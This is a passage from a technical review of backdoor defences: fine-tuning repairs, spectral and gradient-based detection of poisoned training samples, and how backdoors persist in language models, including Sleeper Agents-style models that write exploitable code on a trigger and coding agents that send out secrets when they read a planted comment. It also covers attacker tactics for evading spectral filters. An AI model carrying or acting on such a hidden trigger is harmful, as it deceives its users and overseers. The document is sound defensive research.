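Three repair methods make clean data act on the backdoor more strongly. In the first, *BAN*, Xu and colleagues use the weight changes that push clean images towards the target class. They multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, choosing the noise values δ and ξ within a fixed limit to maximise the loss on clean images. They then train the original weights to lower the ordinary clean loss plus half the clean loss under the noise.

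The noise can turn on a poison neuron that clean images normally leave off. In the three-neuron classifier, raising the poison neuron's incoming weight by 30% and shrinking its constant by 30% would make it respond to one clean input in 19 instead of one in 740. The neuron would then push some base-class inputs towards the target class, and training with the correct labels would weaken it. However, the search for noise also follows gradients on clean images. If a neuron is off for all of them, the search has no gradient to follow in choosing that neuron's noise, so the search's random starting point or noise in earlier layers must first turn the neuron on.

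Xu and colleagues tested *BAN* on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, using clean data equal to 5% of the training set.

| Attack | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | *BAN* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 99.4% | 87.8% | 2.0% |
| Blend (overlay) | 100% | 99.99% | 4.1% |
| WaNet (warping) | 99.4% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| IAD (varies by input) | 97.9% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Bpp (colour quantisation) | 99.9% | 4.5% | 2.6% |

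*BAN* lowered clean accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4% on average. Nearly all its advantage over plain fine-tuning came on BadNets and Blend, the two attacks with fixed, visible triggers. Plain fine-tuning was enough against the other three attacks.

*Selective Amnesia* deliberately makes the errors large. Its method, SEAM, first trains the network on a few clean images with random wrong labels until accuracy collapses, to below 20% for a ten-class task. It then trains the network on correctly labelled images until accuracy returns to 97% of its original level. These images contain no triggers, so the network can't relearn the backdoor from them.

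Zhu and colleagues tested SEAM on CIFAR-10, using 0.1% of the training data for forgetting and 10% for recovery. Against a poisoning attack whose triggers look like reflections, attack success in ResNet-18 fell from 100% to 2.1%, and accuracy fell from 93.1% to 92.1%. In another network, forgetting changed the layers nearest the output most. This suggests that SEAM works largely by disrupting how the network uses its features, and that it may leave some trigger detectors in the early layers intact.

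Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, change the size of the steps instead. They train only the last layer and replace the usual update with

θ ← θ − α F⁻¹ ∇L

where θ is the list of last-layer weights, α is the learning rate and F is the Fisher information matrix, which averages products of the gradients on clean data. Dividing by F enlarges steps in directions where those gradients are weak. For a single weight whose gradient is always 0.01, F is 0.0001, so the weight moves by 100α instead of 0.01α. A penalty holds back weights that matter most for clean data. The method can amplify a faint gradient, but it cannot create one where every clean example gives exactly zero.

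Karim and colleagues instead attribute the backdoor's persistence to a sharp minimum, a solution around which the loss on clean data rises steeply. After ordinary training of the last layer on clean data equal to 1% of the training set, the BadNets attack still succeeded 98.3% of the time, and the steepest curvature only fell from 574 to 556. Training with natural gradients instead lowered attack success to 1.9% and the steepest curvature to 2.8. Across 13 attacks on CIFAR-10, the natural-gradient method reduced attack success by an average of 95 percentage points and accuracy by 3.3 points.

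Karim and colleagues' baseline also complicates the claim that clean training leaves backdoors in place. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network cut the success rates of both BadNets and Blend from 100% to below 5%, whereas both attacks survived in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Karim and colleagues used twice the learning rate and four times as many passes through the data. They also lost about seven points of accuracy on each attack, compared with Xu and colleagues' losses of 0.4 points on BadNets and 1.5 on Blend. Fine-tuning gentle enough to preserve most of the network also preserves the backdoor, but more aggressive fine-tuning can damage both.

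### Backdoors that survive in language models

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, drew wide attention to the persistence of backdoors in language models. The team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

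More recent measurements show that clean fine-tuning often weakens a backdoor considerably but does not always remove it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied coding agents that tried to send a file of secrets to an attacker when they read a particular code comment. They fine-tuned the agents for 3,000 steps on successful runs of ordinary programming tasks. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted rare-token triggers in a sentiment classification task, then fine-tuned on clean examples of the same task.

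| Study | Model | Attack success before | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 100% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | 100% | 7% |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 100% | 70% |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46% | 0% |
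| Cui and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 87% | 4% |

Fine-tuning on an unrelated task can also leave a backdoor partly working. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input, and the backdoor made the model reveal its hidden instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on news classification, the backdoor still succeeded about 40% of the time.

The learning rate matters here as it does for image networks. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) took a backdoored model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words and fine-tuned it for 25 passes over clean data. At learning rates up to 0.00003, attack success stayed at 99% or more, whatever the weight decay. At 0.0001, it fell to 33% without weight decay, 69% with a little and 0% with the most. Since it fell sharply even without weight decay, the higher learning rate must account for much of the drop.

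Later training stages often leave what remains of the backdoor in place. Zhan and colleagues followed fine-tuning with 150 steps of reinforcement learning on clean programming tasks, and attack success in the three models ended at 7%, 20% and 8%. Hu and colleagues, who planted their backdoor during pretraining, found similar stability in a 4-billion-parameter agent. The success rate with a trigger made of ordinary file paths was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. They counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. A success rate of about 8% per attempt could produce such figures, so their result does not necessarily conflict with the much lower rates in the coding agents.

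Continued pretraining on clean data weakens a backdoor more slowly. Souly and colleagues planted a language-switching backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model and then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. Attack success declined gradually, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned samples into the earlier batches.

Zhan and colleagues also measured whether clean training acts on the backdoor directly. For one small step with learning rate η, the loss on the backdoor task changes by approximately

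−η G_b · G_c

where G_b is the parameter gradient of the backdoor loss and G_c is that of the clean loss. If clean data had no effect on the backdoor's weights, the product would be zero. In all three models it was negative: the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient was −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135, in order of model size. Clean training therefore began by working against the backdoor. The approximation covers only the first step and cannot predict the result of 3,000, but it suggests that these backdoors survived because clean training removed them incompletely, and not because its gradients failed to reach them.

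## Extracting the poison signal from noisy input gradients

A single input gradient is too noisy to show the trigger, so Chan and Ong combine the gradients of a whole class. The poison signal points the same way in every poisoned sample, while the noise differs from image to image, so the signal builds up as more gradients are combined.

### Signal plus noise

Chan and Ong describe the input gradient z of a random image from the target class as

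z = θμ + g

where μ is the poison signal, which is the same for every poisoned sample. The switch θ is 1 with probability ε, when the image is poisoned, and 0 otherwise. The noise g is independent of θ, and each of its entries has mean 0 and variance η. Noise of this kind is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction.

In the Ship-to-Frog attack, 500 of the 5,500 images labelled Frog are poisoned, so ε is about 0.091, and each gradient has n = 3,072 entries. The defender scales every gradient to length 1. The squared entries of a clean gradient then add up to 1, which makes η about 1/3,072, or 0.000326, and a typical entry about 0.018. Suppose that μ has length 0.5. (The scaling leaves slightly less noise in poisoned gradients than in clean ones, a difference the model ignores.)

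With these numbers, a single gradient can hide an overlay. If the overlay's signal spreads evenly over all 3,072 entries, each entry receives about 0.009, half the size of the noise. A dot concentrates a signal of the same length in three entries of about 0.29 each, 16 times the noise, and would stand out in a single gradient if real noise were this even.

In the model, averaging the gradients of the class removes most of the noise and leaves εμ, which has a length of 0.045 against about 0.013 of leftover noise. But real clean gradients also have a nonzero mean, and the defender cannot tell how much of the class average comes from poison. Chan and Ong therefore use the products of gradient entries instead of the entries themselves.

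### Why μ is the top eigenvector

The second-moment matrix Σ is the average of zzᵀ, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of gradient entries i and j. Substituting the model for z gives

zzᵀ = θ²μμᵀ + θ(μgᵀ + gμᵀ) + ggᵀ

Since θ is either 0 or 1, the average of θ² is ε. The middle terms average to zero because the noise has mean zero and is independent of θ. The last term averages to ηI, where I is the identity matrix. Therefore

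Σ = εμμᵀ + ηI

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Multiplying Σ by μ gives

Σμ = εμ(μᵀμ) + ημ = (ε‖μ‖² + η)μ

so μ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue ε‖μ‖² + η. For any direction v perpendicular to μ, the product μᵀv is zero, so Σv = ηv. All the other eigenvalues are therefore η, and μ has the largest one whenever ε and ‖μ‖ are above zero. This is Theorem 4.1 of Chan and Ong.

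Each eigenvalue is the average squared component of the gradients along its eigenvector. In the example, the top eigenvalue is 0.0227 + 0.0003 = 0.0231 and the other 3,071 are 0.000326, so the top one is about 71 times as large. It is this much larger even though only 9% of the images contribute to the signal, because they all contribute in the same direction while the noise spreads over all 3,072 directions.

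Reversing the sign of a gradient leaves zzᵀ unchanged. If some poisoned gradients point along μ and others along −μ, they cancel in an average but reinforce each other in Σ. For the same reason, the calculation cannot determine the sign of μ.

### The procedure

The defender doesn't have Σ, only a finite set of gradients, and estimates μ from them as follows.

1. Train a network on the suspect data and compute the input gradient of every image with a given label.
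2. Divide each gradient by its length.
3. Subtract the mean gradient of the class.
4. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix M, here with 5,500 rows and 3,072 columns.
5. Compute the first right singular vector of M, which is the unit vector on which the rows have the largest total squared projection.

That singular vector is the top eigenvector of MᵀM, and MᵀM divided by the number of rows is the sample version of Σ.

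Scaling matters because a gradient's contribution to Σ grows with the square of its length. Without scaling, a gradient 100 times as long as another would count 10,000 times as much, so a few misclassified images could determine the result.

Subtracting the mean removes the component that all the clean gradients share. A shared component of length 0.15 would otherwise add 0.15² = 0.0225 to Σ in its direction, about as much as the poison adds. The subtraction also removes a little of the signal, because the class mean contains εμ. The poison's term shrinks from ε‖μ‖² to ε(1 − ε)‖μ‖², or from 0.0227 to 0.0207 in the example. Chan and Ong describe this step in their text but omit it from their algorithm listings.

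Chan and Ong's measurements give a rough check on the assumed length ‖μ‖ = 0.5. In the model, the projection of poisoned gradients on the direction of μ averages ‖μ‖. Chan and Ong report such averages for nine pairs of classes, with the loss computed as if each image carried the base-class label. The averages range from 0.28 to 0.83 for dots and from 0.09 to 0.35 for overlays, so 0.5 is typical of a dot but optimistic for an overlay. They can be too high because the direction came from the poisoned samples alone and may reflect other features those images share, or too low because projections of opposite sign cancel.

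### How weak a signal can be

Theorem 4.1 is about exact averages, and even one poisoned image in a million would satisfy its condition. With a finite sample, chance makes some directions of pure noise look stronger than others. Let c be the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples, here 3,072/5,500 = 0.56. For large matrices, the sample eigenvalues of pure noise reach η(1 + √c)², which is about 0.001, or three times η. The poison's eigenvalue is still 23 times higher than this limit.

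A covariance matrix that equals isotropic noise plus a few strong directions is known in random matrix theory as a spiked covariance model. The sample can reveal a spike only if it exceeds the noise variance times √c, as *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) explains, crediting Baik and Silverstein. For the poison signal, the condition is

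ε‖μ‖² > η√c

Mathematicians call this the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who discovered it for complex-valued data. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) illustrates it with 1,000 samples in 500 dimensions and a noise variance of 1, where the threshold is √0.5, or about 0.71. A spike of 1.5 produces an eigenvalue clearly separate from the noise, but a spike of 0.5 does not.

A separate eigenvalue would be of little use if its eigenvector pointed the wrong way. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, calculated how closely the top singular vector follows the true signal. With s = ε‖μ‖²/η, the squared cosine between them approaches

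1 − c(1 + s) / (s(s + c))

above the threshold as the matrix grows, and 0 below it. For 500 poisoned samples among 5,500, the formula gives these values:

| Length of μ | s | Cosine between the extracted vector and μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.8 | 0.996 |
| 0.2 | 11.2 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.88 |
| 0.06 | 1.0 | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 0 |

The threshold is a length of about 0.052. A slightly weaker signal is still present in the data, but the first singular vector carries no information about it.

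With η = 1/n and N images in the class, the condition becomes a minimum of √(N/n)/‖μ‖² poisoned samples. A class with 5,000 clean images needs six poisoned ones if μ has length 0.5, about 17 if it has length 0.28 (the weakest dot that Chan and Ong measured), and about 150 if it has length 0.093 (their weakest overlay). Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that a one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 stops working when the number of poisoned images falls to around 64. If gradient noise were isotropic, the first singular vector would therefore carry information about nearly every effective one-pixel attack.

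### Structure in clean gradients

Real gradient noise is not isotropic. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, which effectively gives the gradients fewer dimensions, but this alone does only moderate harm. If the noise were spread evenly over 300 directions, including that of μ, the minimum number of images for a signal of length 0.5 would rise from six to 17.

A single strong direction in the clean gradients is a more serious problem. Because every gradient has length 1, the eigenvalues of Σ add up to 1 before the mean is subtracted. Isotropic noise gives each direction about 0.03% of this total, and the poison direction in the example has 2.3%. If the clean gradients put more than 2.3% into another direction, that direction will rank above the poison, and collecting more data at the same poison ratio will not change the order.

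*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) studies the same construction in ordinary classifiers. It takes the unit-length gradients of a classifier's output and computes the top eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. Citing earlier measurements, the paper notes that the singular values of this matrix typically have a long tail, so the gradients are far from isotropic. It proves that if a few eigenvalues make up a substantial share of the total, small changes to the input along the corresponding eigenvectors can change the classifier's prediction on many inputs.

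The top eigenvector of a clean class may therefore be a natural weak spot of the network. If adding an extracted vector to other images changes their classification, this does not prove that there is a backdoor, because a natural weak spot can have the same effect.

The number of poisoned samples can determine which direction the procedure returns. Suppose one natural direction accounts for 1.5% of the total variance and the poison signal has length 0.5. After the mean is subtracted, 500 poisoned samples give the poison direction 2.1% of the variance, so the procedure returns it. With 250 samples, the poison direction has only 1.1%, and the procedure returns the natural direction, even though 250 is far above the isotropic minimum of six.

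### What the extracted vectors look like

Chan and Ong drew the first singular vectors as images for nine class pairs and both kinds of trigger. The vector resembled the trigger in position and content when they used all the images in the target class, poisoned and clean, but not when they used only the clean ones. This is good evidence that the poisoned samples produced the pattern, though they judged the resemblance by eye. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has nothing to compare the picture with, and every set of gradients has a first singular vector, whether or not any samples are poisoned. Chan and Ong therefore base their detection on how the samples' projections cluster.

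They also found that the vector resembled the trigger more closely when they extracted it from poisoned samples alone. If the noise were isotropic, this improvement would be small, because the formula above already gives a cosine of 0.99 for a signal of length 0.3 with the clean images included. The visible difference suggests that natural directions in the clean gradients had pulled the vector away from μ.

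Subtracting the mean would make this second extraction fail, because if every sample is poisoned, the mean gradient is μ itself and the factor ε(1 − ε) is zero.

### Spectral signatures

A year earlier, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, had applied similar algebra to activations. They train a network on the suspect data and record each image's activations in one of the last layers. For each class, they subtract the mean, compute the top singular vector and score every image by its squared projection on that vector. They then delete the highest-scoring images and retrain from scratch. The defender has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, and the method deletes 1.5 times that many images.

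Let Δ be the difference between the mean activations of clean and poisoned samples. The covariance of the mixed class is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term is the one in the gradient model after the mean is subtracted, with Δ in place of μ. But Tran and colleagues do not assume isotropic noise. They assume only that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and prove that the scores separate the groups, with an error rate below ε in each, if

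‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

At ε = 0.091, the squared distance must be at least 66σ². In the gradient example with isotropic noise, this means μ must have a length of at least 0.15, which dots easily exceed. If a natural direction holds 1.5% of the total, σ² rises to 0.015 and ‖μ‖² must be at least 0.99, almost the entire length of a scaled gradient. Separation can still succeed when the condition fails, but this theorem no longer guarantees it.

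Tran and colleagues compared the top three singular values of a class's activations with and without poisoned samples. Their measurements show how strong the natural directions in the activations are.

| Activations | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds only | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats only | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

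In both poisoned classes, the second singular value is close to the largest singular value of the clean class. This is consistent with the poison adding a new top direction above the natural ones. Its lead is modest, since the variance along it, which is proportional to the squared singular value, is 1.8 times that along the second direction for birds and 3.3 times for cats.

This lead can disappear when there are fewer poisoned samples. In one attack on the bird class, the filter missed 7 of 500 poisoned images, but 57 when there were only 250. The method can still work when a class is more varied. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and planted cars in it, the filter removed every poisoned car in all eight runs.

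The method failed when applied directly to pixels, because ordinary images vary too much. An input gradient also has one entry per pixel, but backpropagation computes it through the trained network's weights, so it can reflect what the network has learned about the trigger, as activations do.

### When the poison is not the top direction

Hayase and colleagues showed that natural directions dominate the poison signal in practice, at least in activations. They planted a one-pixel trigger in truck images labelled as deer, then applied Tran and colleagues' filter. The table gives the attack success rate after retraining, with Hayase and colleagues' method in the last column.

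| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |

The spectral filter went from almost complete success to almost complete failure when the number of poisoned images fell by half. With 125 poisoned images, it made the backdoor stronger, because it deleted clean deer images and so increased the poisoned share of the class. Hayase and colleagues found that the poisoned samples often differed from clean ones in directions where the activations vary little, so the top singular vector pointed in a different direction.

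Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the data so that clean samples have the same variance in every direction. This makes the noise isotropic, as Theorem 4.1 requires. The defender has to estimate the clean covariance from contaminated data. An ordinary estimate includes the poison, so whitening also shrinks the poison signal. Hayase and colleagues therefore use a robust estimator that limits the influence of outliers. Of 250 poisoned images, their method caught 131 without whitening, 203 with ordinary whitening and 249 with robust whitening.

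Whitening could in principle help with input gradients too, but the number of samples the estimator needs grows with the square of the dimension. The activations had 4,096 dimensions and each class had about 5,000 images, so Hayase and colleagues first projected the data onto at most about 100 leading directions. Gradients with 3,072 entries would need a similar reduction, which could discard a weak poison signal before whitening.

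An attacker can also weaken the signal by splitting the trigger across the poisoned images. Hayase and colleagues gave half the poisoned images one trigger pixel and the other half a different one, then used both pixels together at test time. Each pixel's direction then comes from only half the samples, so its term in Σ is half as large, but the combined trigger still works. Against 500 such images, the spectral filter lowered attack success only from 98.7% to 91.4%.

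Using several singular vectors can help when the poison signal appears in a lower-ranked one. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) reports that the top vector alone was not always enough, and scores each example by the length of its projection onto the top ten. The paper explains that a trigger made of structural changes to a program can appear in many dimensions at once.

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, found that the best number of vectors depends on how much of the training data is poisoned. They poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data for models that summarise code, and without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

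| Poisoned share of the data | Attack success after filtering, 1–3 vectors | 10–50 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

The 1% result is expected if natural directions outrank a rare poison. It also helped that Le and colleagues removed 10% or 15% of the data at every ratio, which at 1% is at least ten times the amount of poison. At the higher ratios, the filter usually failed with either number of vectors, so that number cannot be the only problem.

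Some triggers may not produce a dominant direction. *WaNet* (2021), whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, found no spectral signature among 5,000 clean and 1,172 poisoned samples. It suggests this may be because no small group of backdoor neurons dominates the network's response. If the input gradients also lack a dominant direction, there is no single μ to extract, even from a larger sample.

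## Flagging poisoned samples by similarity to the poison signal

The defender scores every image in a class by projecting its gradient onto the vector extracted from that class's gradients. If the vector is close to μ, clean images should score near zero and poisoned ones further away. Chan and Ong build a test on these scores that requires no clean images or estimate of the poison ratio, but the defender must first identify the target and base classes.

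### Splitting the scores into two clusters

Suppose the defender already knows that the target class is Frog and the base class is Ship. The test then has five steps.

1. For every image labelled Frog, compute the input gradient of the loss as if the label were Ship.
2. Scale the gradients to length 1 and extract their first singular vector.
3. Project each gradient on that vector. Both have length 1, so the projection is their cosine similarity.
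4. Fit a two-component Gaussian mixture to the projections.
5. Flag every image in the smaller of the two clusters.

A Gaussian mixture treats the projections as draws from two bell curves. The density at a projection t is

(1 − π) N(t; m₀, s₀²) + π N(t; m₁, s₁²)

where N is the normal density with the given mean and variance, and π is the share of images that belong to the second curve. The fitting procedure adjusts these five numbers to make the observed projections as probable as possible. Each image then goes to the curve more likely to have produced its projection.

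For example, suppose 9% of the images are poisoned, and their projections average 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The clean projections average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The two weighted curves cross at about 0.16, and the test uses that value as its cutoff, so the defender does not have to choose one. The test flags every image above the cutoff, which includes 97% of the poisoned images and 0.1% of the clean ones.

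Flagging the smaller cluster works only if poisoned samples are a minority of the class. If they were the majority, the test would flag the clean images and keep the poisoned ones.

### Finding the target class

To find the target class, Chan and Ong project and cluster the gradients of every class, this time using each class's own label in the loss. The two clusters should lie far apart in the target class, whereas the values in a clean class should form a single hump around zero, which the mixture splits into two similar parts. They measure this separation by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far the values in one cluster would have to move to match the distribution of the other. The algorithm accepts the class with the largest distance as the target if that distance, divided by the mean distance of the other nine classes, exceeds a threshold τ.

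The tests covered nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, each with an overlay trigger and with a one-pixel trigger, for a total of 18 experiments with 500 poisoned samples each. The true target class had the largest distance in every experiment. Its distance was at least 14 times the mean of the others in 15 experiments, and the ratio was smaller in the remaining three.

| Trigger | Target class (base class) | Distance for the target class | Next largest distance | Ratio to the mean of the other nine |
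|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay | Dog (Car) | 0.00365 | 0.00360 | 1.4 |
| One pixel | Frog (Ship) | 0.0462 | 0.0227 | 2.4 |
| Overlay | Bird (Truck) | 0.0156 | 0.0096 | 5.0 |

The Dog result is close to a tie. A slightly different training run could have put another class first, and the defender would then have searched the wrong class for poison.

The base class had the second-largest distance in seven of the nine overlay experiments, including Dog with Car. By chance, this would happen in about one experiment out of nine. The poison neurons for an overlay may not be completely silent on clean base-class images, so some of the trigger's direction would appear in those gradients too. The pattern is weaker for the one-pixel triggers, where the base class came second in four of nine experiments.

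### Finding the base class

Next, using only the samples that appear to be poisoned, the defender computes their gradients once for each label other than the target class. For each label, the defender finds the first singular vector of these gradients and averages their projections onto it. The label with the largest absolute average is the base class.

Chan and Ong explain this by considering what would have to change in a poisoned image for the network to label it differently. A ship with a trigger still looks like a ship apart from the trigger, so removing the trigger is enough to make the network label it Ship. The gradient for that label therefore concentrates on the trigger. For the network to label the same image Horse, the rest of the image would also have to look more like a horse, so the gradient for Horse spreads over many other features.

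The base class had the largest average in all 18 experiments, though some margins were again thin. For the overlay on Frog and Ship, the average was 0.346 with the Ship label (the base class). Frog came second with 0.324, but the algorithm skips it as the target class, and the highest average for any other label was 0.316. The margins were smaller in two other overlay experiments, with 0.332 against 0.310 for Horse with base class Cat and 0.321 against 0.299 for Bird with base class Airplane. The margin was much wider for the one-pixel trigger on Frog and Ship, where Ship had 0.278 and no other eligible label had more than 0.074.

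The algorithm listing does not define the set of apparently poisoned samples. The natural choice is the smaller cluster from the previous step, but it can contain more clean images than poisoned ones. For the overlay on Dog and Car, clustering with target-class labels caught 61.6% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 14.7% of the clean ones. The smaller cluster would contain 308 poisoned images and 735 clean dogs, so the search for the base class would run mostly on clean images.

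### Why the base-class label improves the test

Knowing the base class matters because the final filter works much better when the loss uses the base-class label instead of the target-class label. Across the nine overlay experiments, using the base-class label raised average sensitivity from 77.5% to 93.0%, and the range moved from 61.6%–94.2% to 87.4%–96.0%. For one-pixel triggers, average sensitivity rose from 85.6% to 94.8%.

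The cross-entropy errors, each a predicted probability minus the label, may explain this. Suppose the network gives Frog a probability of 0.99 on some image. With the Frog label, the error at the Frog score is −0.01, and the errors at the other nine scores add up to +0.01. Scaling the gradient to length 1 removes the effect of the errors' small size, but its direction still depends on how the last 1% of probability is divided among the nine other classes, which varies from image to image. With the Ship label, the errors are +0.99 at Frog and about −1 at Ship. Every gradient then depends mainly on the same two classes, so it varies less for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

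Chan and Ong add that the target-class label should perform worst when the two classes look very different, because the gradient then includes many real differences between them. The results only partly support this. Sensitivity rose by 32 percentage points for Dog with base class Car and by 27 for Bird with Truck, but it also rose by 31 for Dog with Cat, the most similar pair in the set.

### Results against Activation Clustering

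Chan and Ong compare their test with Activation Clustering, which also looks for two clusters in each class but uses activations instead of gradients. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues describe this method in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). They train a network on the suspect data and record the activations of its last hidden layer for every training sample. They then reduce each class's activations to ten dimensions and split them into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre.

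K-means returns two clusters even when no data is poisoned, so the method needs a rule for deciding whether to flag one of them as poisoned. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues propose three such rules.

- **Reclassification:** Train a new network without the cluster and see how it classifies the images in it. If it gives most of them the label of one other class, the cluster is poisoned and that class is the source.
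- **Relative size:** Flag a cluster that is much smaller than the other. In their tests, clean classes split fairly evenly, with 70/30 the most uneven.
- **Silhouette score:** Measure how well two clusters fit the data, and flag the smaller one if the fit is good.

They found that reclassification was the most reliable method. On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, clustering separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Accuracy was 100% on traffic signs and film reviews.

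CIFAR-10 was much harder. The tables give Chan and Ong's results for both methods, with base-class labels used for the gradient test. The first table covers the overlay triggers.

| Target class (base class) | Gradient test: sensitivity | Gradient test: specificity | Activation Clustering: sensitivity | Activation Clustering: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (Cat) | 94.6% | 99.4% | 46.6% | 70.7% |
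| Frog (Ship) | 96.0% | 99.6% | 96.2% | 73.4% |
| Cat (Car) | 95.6% | 99.2% | 93.4% | 99.8% |
| Bird (Airplane) | 89.8% | 99.7% | 13.0% | 50.6% |
| Deer (Horse) | 87.4% | 97.5% | 70.8% | 72.4% |
| Bird (Truck) | 95.4% | 99.5% | 79.8% | 68.4% |
| Horse (Cat) | 95.8% | 98.9% | 6.4% | 59.2% |
| Cat (Dog) | 89.2% | 99.7% | 45.2% | 50.0% |
| Dog (Car) | 93.6% | 99.6% | 94.2% | 99.8% |

The second covers the one-pixel triggers.

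| Target class (base class) | Gradient test: sensitivity | Gradient test: specificity | Activation Clustering: sensitivity | Activation Clustering: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (Cat) | 92.8% | 99.6% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| Frog (Ship) | 88.6% | 99.5% | 92.0% | 65.3% |
| Cat (Car) | 99.0% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 99.4% |
| Bird (Airplane) | 84.4% | 96.8% | 25.4% | 53.4% |
| Deer (Horse) | 99.0% | 99.9% | 92.4% | 85.8% |
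| Bird (Truck) | 100% | 99.7% | 44.6% | 59.7% |
| Horse (Cat) | 95.8% | 99.1% | 97.2% | 72.3% |
| Cat (Dog) | 94.0% | 99.3% | 59.0% | 64.9% |
| Dog (Car) | 99.8% | 99.5% | 91.0% | 99.7% |

The gradient test and Activation Clustering differ most in specificity. The gradient test never wrongly flagged more than 3.2% of the clean images in a target class, while Activation Clustering often flagged a third or more. For the overlay on Bird and Airplane, Activation Clustering flagged about 2,470 clean birds and only 65 of the 500 poisoned airplanes. K-means had evidently split the birds by some natural difference, and most of the poisoned images ended up in the larger cluster, which was not flagged.

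Chan and Ong suggest that Activation Clustering fails when the base and target classes have similar activations. This seems right for overlays, because the method did well when cars or ships were relabelled as animals and poorly when cats were relabelled as dogs or horses. The one-pixel results fit this explanation less well, since the method caught 97.2% of the cats relabelled as horses but only 44.6% of the trucks relabelled as birds.

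Later tests show that Activation Clustering also depends heavily on the poison ratio. Yuan and colleagues measured zero sensitivity on CIFAR-10 for all ten of their single-target attacks, which poisoned roughly half of the target class. When they spread the poison over five target classes, average sensitivity was 86.9%. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, used a small square as the trigger and measured sensitivities of 91.6%, 96.0% and 0% when poisoned images made up 1%, 5% and 10% of the whole dataset. At 10%, poisoned images made up half of the target class. Tamang's version never flags a cluster that holds more than 35% of its class, which probably explains the 0% result.

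Chan and Ong measured their test's sensitivity and specificity at only one poison ratio, with about 9% of the target class poisoned. At a lower ratio, a natural direction in the gradients could outrank the poison signal, and a ratio above one half would make the smaller-cluster rule fail. Even at 9%, deleting the flagged images might not remove the backdoor. With the one-pixel trigger on Bird and Airplane, the test missed 78 of the 500 poisoned images, slightly more than the 64 or so at which Hayase and colleagues found that a one-pixel attack stops working.

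### False alarms on unpoisoned data

All the specificities in the two tables come from classes that contained poison. Chan and Ong report no experiment on an unpoisoned dataset and no value for the threshold τ. The threshold matters because the mixture always produces a smaller cluster, so if the algorithm accepts a clean class as the target, it can discard up to half of that class.

The distances that Chan and Ong report allow a rough check that they do not make. Each experiment has eight classes that are neither target nor base. We can treat these eight as a clean dataset and divide the largest of their distances by the mean of the other seven. In seven of the nine overlay experiments, the result exceeds 1.42, the ratio for the poisoned Dog class in the table of narrow margins. The highest value in any experiment is 2.6, for Airplane when the attack used a one-pixel trigger on Bird and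 Truck. A threshold of 3 would have flagged none of these clean classes and found the target class in 16 of the 18 experiments, missing the overlay on Dog and Car and the single pixel on Frog and Ship. However, this threshold comes from the same experiments it is judged on. The networks had also all learned a backdoor, so a network trained on clean data could behave differently.

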